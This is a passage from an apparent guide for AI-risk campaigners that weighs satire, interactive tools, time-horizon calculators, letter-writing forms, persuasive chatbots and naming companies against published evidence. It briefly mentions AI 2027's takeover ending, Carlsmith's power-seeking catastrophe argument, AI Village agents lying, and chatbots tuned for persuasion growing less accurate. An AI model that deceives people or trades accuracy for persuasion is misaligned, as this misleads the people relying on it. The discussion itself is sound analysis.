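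Artisan's billboard may have helped the campaigners more than the satire did. Senator Bernie Sanders replied to its slogan by asking how displaced workers would survive without jobs or income, which is close to what a campaign about jobs would want a senator to say. He was responding to a crass slogan that the company meant seriously. Sanders had worried about workers long before Artisan existed, so the billboard hardly changed his views, but it gave him an occasion to express them.

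Someone who believes the Castro billboard may also become more worried about AI, which a careless campaign might count as a success. But she would be worried about a company and a product that don't exist. If she later finds out, she may trust the next warning less. Industry groups could fairly say that the campaign had frightened parents with an invented product.

People who miss the joke can also feel mocked. "Stupid. Smelly. Squishy." is just an insult to anyone who doesn't know that the company is fake. Faith's delight in firing people may not amuse someone who recently lost her job. The Reddit user who complained that nobody recognised the satire went on to blame San Francisco's AI boom for making the city toxic, but others could easily blame the people who were fooled.

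Some satire is aimed mainly at people who already agree with it. In October 2026, a parody punk band and a group called Upcycled Brigade put up profane posters in San Francisco mocking AI billboards and billionaire-backed politics (Maxwell, 2026, *San Francisco Artists Fight AI Ad Blitz With Profane Guerrilla Posters*). The posters probably cheered up many people who already hated the billboards. That has some value for a movement that relies on volunteers, but a parent who dislikes swearing is unlikely to join because of them.

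### Who made it

The people behind Replacement.AI did not name themselves. The best clue to their identity is the name Chase Hardin, which is how someone identified himself to the television station KRON4 when it contacted the company through its website in December 2025. He told the reporter that "the punchline is obviously on humanity", according to Hoodline, which wrote its article with the help of AI. Hoodline still described the funder as unknown.

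A press officer at FLI is also named Chase Hardin. About six weeks after KRON4's report, the press officer wrote the press release announcing Protect What's Human and was listed as its contact. That campaign also dealt with children and work. FLI also pays for media projects about AI.

This makes FLI's involvement quite likely but doesn't prove it. A prankster could have borrowed the name of a well-known campaigner's spokesman, or Hardin could have helped friends in his spare time. FLI could also have paid for the project without writing it. Stating as fact that FLI made Replacement.AI requires an admission or a contract, as does accusing OpenAI of paying influencers.

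Hiding the author probably made the joke better at first. Reporters wrote about the mystery, and a charity's logo in the corner would have revealed the joke. But the site asked people to write to their representatives, which gave them a good reason to want to know who was asking. Campaigners have criticised Build American AI for leaving its name off posts by people it paid. That criticism is harder to make if they use anonymous billboards to generate letters to lawmakers.

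Viewers can also recognise satire without knowing who is behind it. In the same year, San Francisco had billboards for "AI parenting" with the slogan "Calibrate your children in real time". Broke-Ass Stuart reports that they came from Abby Connect, which sells virtual receptionist services to small businesses and was promoting its principles for responsible AI. A passer-by who saw that both sets of billboards were jokes about AI and children could not have guessed that one came from a company selling AI tools and the other from people asking for regulation.

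A satirical campaign can be honest without losing the joke if it identifies itself on its website, next to the form. Artificial Life Coach, for example, was satire and had a named funder from the start.

### Experiments on humour and persuasion

The randomised experiments described here tested comedy about politics and climate change, and humour in commercial advertising. None concerned AI, so campaigners can use them to decide what to check in a joke about AI, but not to predict how well it will do.

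People who understand a joke may still dismiss it as only a joke and not let it affect their opinion, which researchers call message discounting. Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne (2007) studied this in *All Joking Aside*, using students and a comedian's material on social issues. Humour made the students pay closer attention to the message and argue with it less, which should have made it persuasive. But they also discounted it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. There was some evidence of a delayed effect a week later, perhaps because people remember what a comedian said for longer than they remember dismissing it as a joke.

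A delayed effect from satire about AI could do harm as well as good. A woman who laughs at the Castro billboard may recall a month later that chatbots romance children, which some have done. She may also recall that making deepfakes of your daughter is "totally legal", although a federal law of May 2025 had already made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. If she remembers the claim but forgets that it was a joke, the campaign will have taught her something false.

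Skurka and colleagues (2018), in *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, compared humour with fear. They worked with the Chicago comedy company Second City on short videos about a weatherman who fails to notice the signs of climate change. Young adults watched a funny, frightening or plainly informative version, then answered questions about their views of the risk and their plans to take part in climate activism. Both humour and fear could encourage activism, with humour working best among the youngest viewers, but fear did more to raise viewers' sense of risk. A campaign whose audience is already worried might therefore use humour to encourage action, while one whose audience isn't worried yet may do better with fear. The evidence is limited, because it comes from one set of videos and measures plans to take part in activism, which are much easier to make than to carry out.

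Reviews that combine many experiments find modest benefits from humour. Eisend (2009), in *A meta-analysis of humor in advertising*, pooled 369 correlations and found that humour increased attention and made people like an advertisement more, but reduced the credibility of its source. That loss matters more to an unfamiliar group warning of human extinction than to a soft drink company. Walter and colleagues (2018), in *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar*, pooled studies of persuasion more broadly and found that humour had a weak positive effect on average.

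Whether people recognise irony can depend partly on their politics. LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009), in *The Irony of Satire*, showed 332 people a clip of Stephen Colbert, a liberal comedian who played a pompous conservative on television. Conservatives found him as funny as liberals did, but they were more likely to think he was only pretending to joke and meant what he said. Similarly, an investor who thinks replacing workers is progress could enjoy Replacement.AI's website and take it as a blunt statement of the truth.

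### The Toronto posters

The closest thing to research on humour about AI is Save the AI, a campaign by designers and researchers at the University of Toronto, described in *Humour as Resistance* (Qiao, Munson and colleagues, 2026). Its premise was that people should give up water, electricity and clean air so that AI can have them. The team designed eleven posters and put each one where people use the thing it mentions. One beside a water fountain read "Are you thirsty? So is your AI". Another, above a coffee machine, said there was no coffee for people because AI needed its fill. Each poster had a QR code linking to a website with the research behind it. Collaborators translated the posters into ten languages and displayed them in 27 cities.

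This design connects the joke to the issue better than a billboard can, because people read about AI's water use while holding an empty bottle and can scan a code for the explanation. It is based on the idea that people pay less attention to harms that seem distant in space or time, and that a physical setting makes those harms seem closer.

The team then collected 32 survey responses, interviewed 17 people, ran two workshops with about 23 participants in total and watched 30 to 40 people react to the posters at a conference. Many found the posters eye-catching and less preachy than ordinary activism. One machine learning researcher had never thought about AI's environmental effects before. Another participant showed the campaign to their mother, which led to a conversation about what AI is. Others started joking in their email signatures about the energy they had saved by writing the message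 themselves.

None of this shows that the posters persuaded people in general. Qiao and colleagues sought out people who had found the campaign meaningful. All survey respondents had some familiarity with AI's social and environmental effects, and nearly a third were extremely familiar with them. The study had no comparison group, so even the researcher who learned something might have learned as much from a plain leaflet. The team reports more than 1,000 social media followers and tens of thousands of post impressions, but says it did not set out to measure engagement.

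The complaints are more useful to other campaigners because they came from people who liked the project. One interviewee thought the posters were fun but easy to tune out. Two did not understand the joke at first and were unsure whether AI's users or the companies were supposed to be responsible. The wording caused this confusion, since "your AI" implies that the thirsty machine belongs to the person at the fountain. The website said clearly that companies and policymakers must take responsibility, but someone who only filled a bottle would not have seen it. Several people in universities and companies admired the posters but were afraid to put them up at work.

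### Testing a satirical line before release

A campaign can find many of these problems cheaply by testing a line on viewers before it pays for a billboard. It needs to know whether viewers recognise the satire, can state the true claim behind it, and change their view of the risk. The Castro line about the daughter, for example, could be tested this way.

The campaign has to write down the true claim behind each line before asking anyone else about it. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, and that Meta removed the passage after the news agency asked about it. The claim behind "Romances her" could therefore be "A major company's rules let its chatbots flirt with children." Nothing similar supports describing deepfakes as "totally legal", so that phrase needs rewriting whatever the audience thinks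 of it.

The campaign then shows the line to strangers, preferably as a photograph on a phone with the web address cut off, since many people will see it that way. A test with twenty people is enough to reveal a common misreading, such as half of them thinking the company is real, but it is far too small to show whether the line changes anyone's opinion.

To test the billboard, the campaign could randomly assign 1,200 people to three equal groups. One would see the billboard, another the true claim behind it in plain words, and the third an unrelated billboard. Asking "Is this satire?" would give away the answer, so people should first say how worried they are about chatbots and children, then explain in their own words what the billboard is telling them about real companies, and finally say who they think put it up. Afterwards, the campaign should tell everyone what was true.

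Suppose the results look like this:

| | Satirical billboard | Plain statement | Unrelated billboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the satire | 60% | – | – |
| Can state the true claim | 30% | 85% | 5% |
| Very worried about chatbots and children | 44% | 46% | 40% |

In these invented figures, most people get the joke, but half of those who get it learn nothing from it. The satire appears to raise worry by four points, but with 400 people in each group the margin of error on that difference is about seven points, so it could easily be due to chance. Narrowing the margin to four points would take about 1,200 people in each group. A sample that large is expensive, but the climate messages that Voelkel tested had effects no larger than four points, and there is no reason to expect a joke to have a larger one.

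A fair test compares how worried people are among everyone who saw the billboard and everyone who didn't, rather than looking only at the 60% who recognised the satire. People who already follow news about AI are more likely to get the joke and may have been worried beforehand. Because Nabi and colleagues found a delayed effect, the campaign should also ask the same people again a week later and check whether they now believe anything the campaign made up.

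With results like these, the plain statement would work better for people who will read it anyway, such as those already reading a leaflet. It might do worse on a street, where far fewer people would stop to read it. If three times as many people read the satirical board, about as many would get the true claim from the joke (three times 30%) as from the plain sentence (85%). The campaign could also try adding a line at the bottom of the joke, such as "We made this company up. Real chatbots have flirted with children." It would be less funny, and fewer people might share it, but someone who saw only the photograph would know what it was about.

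## Building interactive tools

Several groups now build interactive tools about AI risk, which let visitors do things such as make a guess, change a number or argue with a chatbot. A billboard, by contrast, shows everyone the same sentence and leaves someone who misreads it with nobody to ask. A good interactive tool costs much more than a leaflet, mostly because somebody has to keep it accurate. Nearly all the evidence that such tools teach people anything comes from subjects other than AI risk.

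### What the tools are for

CivAI, a non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area, demonstrates what AI can already do to people. In July 2024 it launched the Deepfake Sandbox, a free tool that lets anyone make a fake picture of themselves in under 30 seconds, according to SystemTek's *Experts Launch New Deepfake Tool to Educate Public on AI Capabilities* (2024). The online-safety site StaySafeOnline offers the public a CivAI demonstration of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The visitor picks a public figure, and the software searches public information for that person's weak points and writes an email designed to fool that person. The visitor can reply or click the link, and everything is simulated. CivAI has also shown personalised fakes to legislative staff in Sacramento, as Pluribus News reports. To prevent misuse, it offers its cyberattack demonstrations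 only to organisations it has approved.

AI Digest, run by the charity Sage, explains trends in AI through examples that readers can explore. Its best-known project, the AI Village, gives AI agents a computer, a group chat and a goal, and lets anyone watch what they do. In the first season, the agents raised $2,000 for charity. Four of them later organised an event in a park that drew 23 people, according to AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers*.

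The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes one possible future in detail. It follows a fictional AI company month by month until its systems can improve themselves. A chart beside the text changes as the reader scrolls, and the reader eventually chooses between an ending where the company slows down and one where it races on and the AI kills nearly everyone.

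AISafety.info, started by the YouTube presenter Rob Miles, answers questions about AI risk. Its *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI* describes hundreds of human-written answers, including replies to objections, and a chatbot for less common questions.

In Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017), the player is an AI whose job is to make paperclips. The player starts by selling them one at a time and ends by turning the universe into paperclips, without ever having to do anything except what the game rewards. The game is the most enjoyable of these tools and the least informative about real AI systems.

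AI Money Watch, a spending tracker from the progressive group Demand Progress, uses official election filings to show voters where the super PAC Leading the Future has spent money and which candidates it has endorsed, according to Common Dreams. ControlAI has a form for writing to lawmakers. Miotti and colleagues report that people have used the group's tools to send more than 200,000 messages, an average of nearly seven per person.

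A campaign should decide which of these jobs it needs done before it hires a programmer. A form for writing to a senator is no use to people who have never heard of extinction risk, and those who are ready to write don't need to play a game first.

### Why doing might teach more than reading

The usual argument for interactive tools is that they let a visitor predict an answer, see the real one, and then change the assumptions. Because she has committed to a prediction, she notices when it is wrong. Changing the assumptions shows her which ones affect the answer, whereas someone reading an article can easily skip the paragraph that lists them.

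Some evidence supports the first two steps. In *Explaining the Gap*, Kim, Reinecke and Hullman (2017) asked some people to predict the data in a chart before they saw it. Those who then saw the gap between their guess and the real data remembered the data better than people who had only looked at the chart.

The closest parallel to the third step is World Climate, an exercise in which participants play countries negotiating over emissions and enter their offers into a computer model that calculates how much the planet would warm. Rooney-Varga and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2,042 participants in eight countries before and after playing. Participants knew more afterwards, and 81% said they were more motivated to act on climate change. But the study had no comparison group, and people who have just spent hours negotiating about the climate may be inclined to tell the organisers that they feel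 motivated.

All of this assumes that visitors use the controls. Gregor Aisch, who made interactive graphics for the New York Times, wrote in 2017 that only about 10% to 15% of visitors to an interactive page clicked on its buttons. If that is typical, at least 85% of visitors to a calculator will see only the number it shows when the page opens.

### Bad News and the inoculation trials

The tools with the most evidence are games about misinformation. They rely on inoculation, which means warning people about a misleading technique and showing them a weak example so that they resist it later. Psychologists at Cambridge and the Dutch group DROG released one such game, *Bad News*, in 2018. The player runs a fake news site for about 15 minutes, collecting followers and earning badges for six techniques, including impersonating an official account and inventing a conspiracy.

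Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), two of the game's designers, analysed ratings from about 15,000 visitors to its website. Players rated misleading posts as less reliable after the game than before. The visitors had chosen to play, and there was no comparison group. Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) fixed this by randomly assigning 198 people to play either *Bad News* or *Tetris*. The *Bad News* players became better at resisting fake posts and more confident in their judgements.

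How long the effect lasts seems to depend on reminders. Maertens and colleagues (2021) ran three experiments with 515 people in total, again using *Tetris* for comparison. When they tested people at regular intervals, the effect lasted at least three months, apparently because the repeated tests worked as practice. Without regular testing, it shrank and was no longer statistically significant after two months.

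Maertens and colleagues (2025) later ran five experiments with 11,759 people and found that inoculation by text or video could remain effective for a month, while the effect of games seemed to fade faster. A campaign that pays for a game because it assumes interaction is more memorable than reading would be going against the best available evidence.

There is also a dispute about what players learn. Suppose a player sees ten true headlines and ten false ones. Before the game she believes eight true ones and four false ones, and afterwards she believes six true ones and two false ones. She now falls for half as many fakes, but she has also stopped believing two true headlines. She has become more suspicious without getting better at telling true from false. Better judgement would mean believing eight true headlines and two false ones.

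Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about the pandemic, with a statistical method that separates the ability to tell true from false news from a general tendency to call news false. When the true and false items were comparable, the games did not improve players' ability to tell them apart. Players called more items of both kinds false. Since most people see mostly true news, this could leave them worse informed.

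The game's supporters have two replies. Leder and colleagues (2024) found that players did get better at telling true from false if the game ended with a practice round with feedback on which answers were right. Simchon and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 inoculation experiments with about 37,000 people and found that inoculation improved judgement without making people more suspicious in general. Van der Linden co-wrote both papers, and the pooled experiments included videos and texts as well as games. Inoculation can probably improve judgement, but a game without feedback may not.

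A campaign could easily adapt the idea to AI. The player might work for an AI company's advertising agency and earn badges for presenting a forecast as a fact or leaving out how a test was run. The practice round at the end would have to include accurate claims by companies, such as GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath. Otherwise players might learn to disbelieve everything said about AI, including the campaign's own claims.

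Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of CivAI's demonstrations, AI Digest's explainers, *AI 2027*, AISafety.info or any other tool about AI risk. A useful trial would compare the tool with a plain page of text containing the same facts, because comparing it with nothing would only show that people know more about AI after learning about it.

### A calculator of how long a task AI can complete

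According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, no other statistic about AI has caught the public's attention like the chart of "time horizons" from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models. A campaign could turn the chart into a calculator. The arithmetic takes one line, but almost everything else depends on the designer's choices, so building one is a good way to learn what can go wrong.

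METR times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the AI works, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for people new to a project, such as freelancers, and an experienced employee would often need less time.

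The calculator needs a starting horizon and a doubling time. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

16 × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours

If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, to 128 hours. The calculator could offer three doubling times: seven months, which was METR's original estimate; four months, from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026); and 89 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024. The 89-day estimate comes from a January revision in which METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

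| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 53 hours | 172 hours |
| 4 months | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |
| 89 days | 275 hours | about 4,700 hours |

The answers, measured in working time, range from a little over a week to almost seven weeks after one year, and from about a month to more than two years after two years.

A visitor might guess that the horizon will be 100 hours in a year. She will learn that she was too worried if the default doubling time is seven months, but not worried enough if it is four. Most visitors will not touch the slider, so whoever chooses the default decides what they learn. A campaigner could use people's poor grasp of doubling to justify picking the most startling setting.

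The starting point is no more certain than the growth rate. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because too few of the tasks it was using were hard enough to defeat the best models. Every figure in the table is above 16 hours. Measurements below that limit are also rough. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes a METR researcher as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." For example, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

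The growth rate has proved more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But people differ a good deal in how fast they work, and a consistent error as large as those differences would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 128-hour answer would then become a range of 56 to 294 hours, about as wide as the range from all three doubling times. Combining the two ranges gives 23 to 632 hours, or three working days to almost four months.

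A calculator also assumes that each doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

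Some forecasters also assume that the doublings speed up, as *AI 2027* does in part of its modelling. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon after a year is 167 hours instead of 128, a fairly small difference. But the doubling times add up to only 40 months (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on), so the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years. The result is almost the same if the starting horizon is one hour or one minute. A visitor who ticks a box marked "progress accelerates" would not know that this makes the starting measurement nearly irrelevant.

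The last problem is whether a visitor can learn anything about ordinary work from the horizon. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from it, because the tasks are artificial and the people who timed them were a small, biased sample. METR itself says its tasks are "cleaner" than real jobs, since a computer can mark them and they rarely involve other people.

Companies have begun to publish figures on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents could complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, up from 23% in March. That puts their time horizon at perhaps three hours. A calculator that started there and doubled the horizon every four months would show 24 hours after a year. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says that progress on real tasks at OpenAI between June and October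 was much slower than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. OpenAI's figures are one company's estimates of its own work, so they shouldn't simply replace METR's. But a success rate on real tasks that doubles in seven months is hardly reassuring, so a campaign could show both sets of figures with little harm to its case.

### Defaults, ranges, sources and updates

The campaign would be more honest if it gave the calculator no single default. The page could open with all three growth rates as lines on one chart and let the visitor pick one to examine. If the page must open on one rate, the campaign should write down its reason for choosing that rate before calculating the result. A four-month doubling time is defensible because it is a recent figure and lies between the other two.

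The page should also give a reason for moving the slider each way. *AI 2027*'s critics expect a slowdown, and so does *METR Time Horizons*, a post whose headline figure is growth of about ten times a year. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once a training method called reinforcement learning takes up a large share of companies' computing. On the other side, METR reported in November 2026 that development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence.

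The range should be at least as prominent as the central figure. "About three working weeks, but it could be three days or four months" is less exciting than "128 hours", but it is what the calculation supports. The chart's line could be dotted above 16 hours, with METR's warning next to it instead of on a separate methods page. The label should also include the success rate, because an assistant that fails half the time can't be left alone with three weeks of work.

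Each number needs a link to its source. The factor of 2.3, for example, is one blogger's estimate of how large an error could be, and a visitor may reasonably give it less weight than METR's own interval. If the campaign chose a number itself, the page should say so.

Updates are where most of these tools will fail, because donors like to pay for a launch and nobody is eager to pay for the third year of maintenance. McCreary, in *AI Doubling Rate*, took five hours as the horizon in November 2025, assumed a seven-month doubling time and projected ten hours for June 2026. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had passed ten hours by February. (Ten hours was still comfortably inside the confidence interval, so the page was out of date without being clearly wrong.)

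Past measurements change too. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its model that had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut to the 16 hours would have reduced the calculator's 128 hours to 102. In November, METR replaced the tasks themselves with a set that includes much longer and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The warning about 16 hours applied to the old tasks, but a campaign can't just delete it and keep using the old figures, because the old and new horizons come from different tests.

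So every page needs a date, a list of changes, a named person who checks it and an expiry date. If the horizon really doubles every four months, a starting figure that is three months old is already about 40% below the current one. A calculator that nobody has checked for three months should replace its answer with a note saying so.

### Staged demonstrations and false precision

In December 2023 Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to talk fluently with a man about what he was drawing and doing with his hands. Google had prompted the model with still images and text, and had shortened its response times for the video. A campaign's demonstration can mislead the public in the same way, even with real footage, if staff run it forty times and show only the one success.

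CivAI describes its demonstrations as "incontrovertible" because people can interact with them. In the Hermiston Herald's *Cybersecurity group put me through shocking cyberattack demo*, co-founder Lucas Hansen calls them "not falsifiable because it's happening right there", presumably meaning that nobody could accuse them of being faked. But a live demonstration can still be staged. A convincing phishing email shows that AI can write one, which is worth knowing, but not how often the emails are that good, how many people fall for them or whether a spam filter would have stopped them.

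A demonstration's designers can answer some of these questions by giving the number of attempts and failures and the model's name and date. Visitors should also be able to type something the designers didn't prepare for. AI Digest is good at disclosing failures. Its reports on the AI Village have titles about errors, hallucinations and lies, and one describes how more capable AI raised less money. Readers of these reports are more likely to believe AI Digest when it reports that the agents did something alarming.

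Realism can also hurt people. StaySafeOnline warns that the AI in CivAI's voice simulation, *We Need to Talk*, may cry or yell. This is reasonable preparation for a scam in which a caller imitates a relative, but without a warning it could distress someone whose family has already been through one.

Risk calculators have a different fault. They make guesses look precise. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of Oxford University, estimated how likely computers were to take over 702 occupations, and websites soon let people look up their own. The figure for accountants was 94%. Frey and Osborne concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk. Three years later Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the tasks people do within each occupation, which vary widely, and put the share at 9%. Accountants who looked up their job could not tell from the 94% how much the estimate depended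 on the method.

Calculators of extinction risk are worse, because they multiply several guesses together. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the argument for catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six steps and gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. (He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.) Lowering every step by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, while raising each by ten, stopping at 100%, gives about 13%. Few people know their own opinions on such questions to within ten points, so an answer of "5.1%" would be too precise for either Carlsmith or a visitor to the page. The six steps are still useful because two people can use them to find where they disagree. A tool could let visitors enter their probabilities, show which step matters most to their answer, and leave out the total.

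Scenarios have the same weakness when they come with a date. *AI 2027* described 2027 as a plausible year, and its authors' median forecasts were somewhat later, but most people are more likely to remember the year in the title. In November 2025 its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was forecasting around 2030. A year later, Mother Jones quoted him as saying that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, would happen in 2027 "after all". Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but someone who read the scenario once, in the summer of 2025, doesn't know what its authors think now. Even sympathetic readers disagree about the date. thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%, and worries that some people are treating that year as the baseline.

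### Letters that all look the same

A form for writing to lawmakers makes it easy to send a letter, but lawmakers give such letters less weight because they are so easy to send. The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, has surveyed their staff. More than nine in ten said that individual emails from constituents would have at least some influence on an undecided lawmaker, while just over half said the same of identical emails.

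Staff may underestimate how much the emails affect their bosses, though. Bergan (2009) ran a field experiment in New Hampshire in which advocacy groups asked their members to email randomly chosen legislators about a workplace smoking bill. Those legislators were roughly 20 percentage points more likely than the others to vote for it. The experiment covered one bill in a state where each legislator represents only a few thousand people, so an email there probably comes from someone who lives nearby.

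The quality of each message matters because ControlAI's campaigns currently produce few messages per legislator. About 2% of its subscribers act when it emails them, so a request to all 180,000 produces about 3,600 messages, or about eight per member if all of them go to the US House of Representatives. Staff might mention eight emails at their Monday meeting if the senders describe their own jobs and children, but could easily overlook eight identical ones. Miotti and colleagues hope for two million subscribers, which would produce 40,000 messages at the same rate, and they would aim these at a few states.

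The simplest improvement is an empty box at the top of the form that asks why the sender cares. Fewer people will finish the form, and nobody knows how many identical letters it takes to match the effect of one personal letter, so a campaign would have to try both versions. It should be much more careful about having a language model write a different letter for each person. Kreps and Kriner (2023) sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3, an early language model. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails almost as often as the students'. A campaign could therefore go undetected for a while, but once staff found out, they would have a good excuse to ignore every letter about AI, including those that people had spent an evening writing.

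### Chatbots that persuade

A chatbot can answer a visitor's own objection at any hour, as many times as she likes. The AISafety.info chatbot searches a collection of AI safety articles and blog posts for passages relevant to the question, and a language model then writes a summary with links. In *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, AISafety.info acknowledges that the chatbot will sometimes make things up and advises visitors to check the links.

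A chatbot's answer can be one-sided even when every quotation is accurate and every link works. Suppose a visitor asks whether AI could really kill everyone. The software searches writing about AI safety, most of it by people who think AI could. The visitor thinks she has looked the question up, when in effect she has heard an advocate's account of both the argument and the objections. *AI Safety Chatbot* asks users to report mistakes and to suggest sources to add or remove, but a visitor who doesn't know the critics' work is unlikely to notice that it is missing.

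Conversation with AI can change people's minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 for three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A fact-checker reviewed a sample of the chatbot's claims and found almost all of them true. A campaigner could take the study as proof that accurate answers persuade.

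In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 British adults, across 707 political issues. A conversation moved opinions roughly 40% to 50% more than a written message from the same model, which is strong evidence that interaction is more persuasive than text. The most persuasive chatbots filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign that adjusts its chatbot to get more visitors to sign a petition may therefore unintentionally train it to exaggerate.

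A campaign's chatbot can fairly argue for the campaign's views, as a leaflet would, but calling that information is misleading. The campaign could say above the text box who runs the chatbot and what they want governments to do. It could add work by Gebru, Witkin, Naam and other critics to the collection the chatbot searches, and give visitors a button that asks for the best case against the last answer. Before launch, it could have a few of those critics question the chatbot for an hour and publish what they thought of the replies. Many people will ask ChatGPT or Claude the same questions anyway, and the companies that make those chatbots have their own interest in the answers and far more users.

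## Deciding whether to criticise companies by name

When a campaign complains that "AI companies" break their promises, each company can assume the complaint is about another. Naming one makes the risk concrete and tells the public who could do something about it. But campaigners depend on the companies for much of what they know, because companies publish the safety reports that critics quote and employ the people who warn outsiders when something goes wrong. If campaigners treat a company as an enemy, it may publish less, and its staff may stop replying to them.

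### The "truth" campaign against smoking

The best-measured precedent is the national "truth" campaign against youth smoking, which the American Legacy Foundation launched in 2000. The largest US tobacco companies had agreed to pay for the foundation in 1998, when they settled lawsuits brought by the attorneys general of 46 states. The campaign aimed its advertisements at rebellious teenagers, who were the most likely to start smoking, and told them how the companies had tried to recruit them.

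In "Body Bags", young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to show how many people died from smoking each day. In "Shredder", two youths with megaphones parked a wood chipper outside an office building and offered it to the staff for shredding their embarrassing documents. One of these was a 1981 report with the line "Today's teenager is tomorrow's potential regular customer."

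Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005) estimated the effect in *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads and youth smoking*, using a survey of about 50,000 school students each spring from 1997 to 2002. The advertisements ran more heavily in some of the country's 210 television markets than in others. The researchers measured exposure by multiplying the percentage of teenagers an advertisement reached by the number of times they saw it, so reaching half of them four times counts as 200. They checked whether students in markets with more exposure smoked less, after allowing for cigarette prices, family background and state tobacco programmes.

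Between 1999 and 2002, the share of students who smoked fell from 25.3% to 18.0%. The researchers estimated that it would have fallen only to 19.6% without the campaign, so the campaign accounts for 1.6 of the 7.3 points, or about 22% of the decline. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates prevention programmes, that means roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers.

This is an impressive result for advertising, but the researchers didn't assign television markets at random, and places with more exposure may have differed in unmeasured ways. The effect may also fade. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns* covered 2002 to 2017 and found no evidence that exposure in the last year of school made people less likely to have started smoking by 19 or 20. Florida had run its own "truth" campaign first. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*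 (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) found that youth smoking there kept falling for a while after the advertisements stopped, then rose among those aged 16 and over.

The tobacco industry ran its own youth campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke". Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, found that young people who remembered "truth" were less likely to start smoking, while those who remembered the industry's version were more likely to say they would smoke soon. (Teenagers who remember an advertisement may differ from those who don't, so this comparison is weaker than the one between television markets.)

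None of these studies tested whether naming a company helps. The advertisements covered addiction and death as well as the industry's conduct, and they mostly didn't name companies. The crew filmed "Shredder" outside Philip Morris's headquarters, but the caption identified Philip Morris only as "a major tobacco company" and the editors blurred the faces inside. The results support exposing what an industry has done, but they don't show whether naming OpenAI or Google would help a campaign.

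### Lorillard's lawsuit

One radio advertisement, "Dog Walker", did name a company. In it, a man rings Lorillard and offers to sell it his dogs' urine, because both urine and cigarettes contain urea, and the employee hangs up on him.

The 1998 settlement barred the foundation from using its advertising for a "personal attack" on, or "vilification" of, any person or company. Lorillard sued, arguing that vilification covered anything that lowered the standing of tobacco companies, which would have ruled out almost any advertisement about their conduct. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed in 2006, holding that vilification means an unfounded denunciation that is also abusive or slanderous.

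The judges accepted that the advertisements referred to tobacco companies, but found the advertisements accurate and mild. Lorillard didn't dispute that the embarrassing reports existed or that smoking killed more than a thousand people a day. The youths in the advertisements were cheerful and offered to help. Even the dog walker claimed only that cigarettes often contain a chemical also found in dog urine, which was true.

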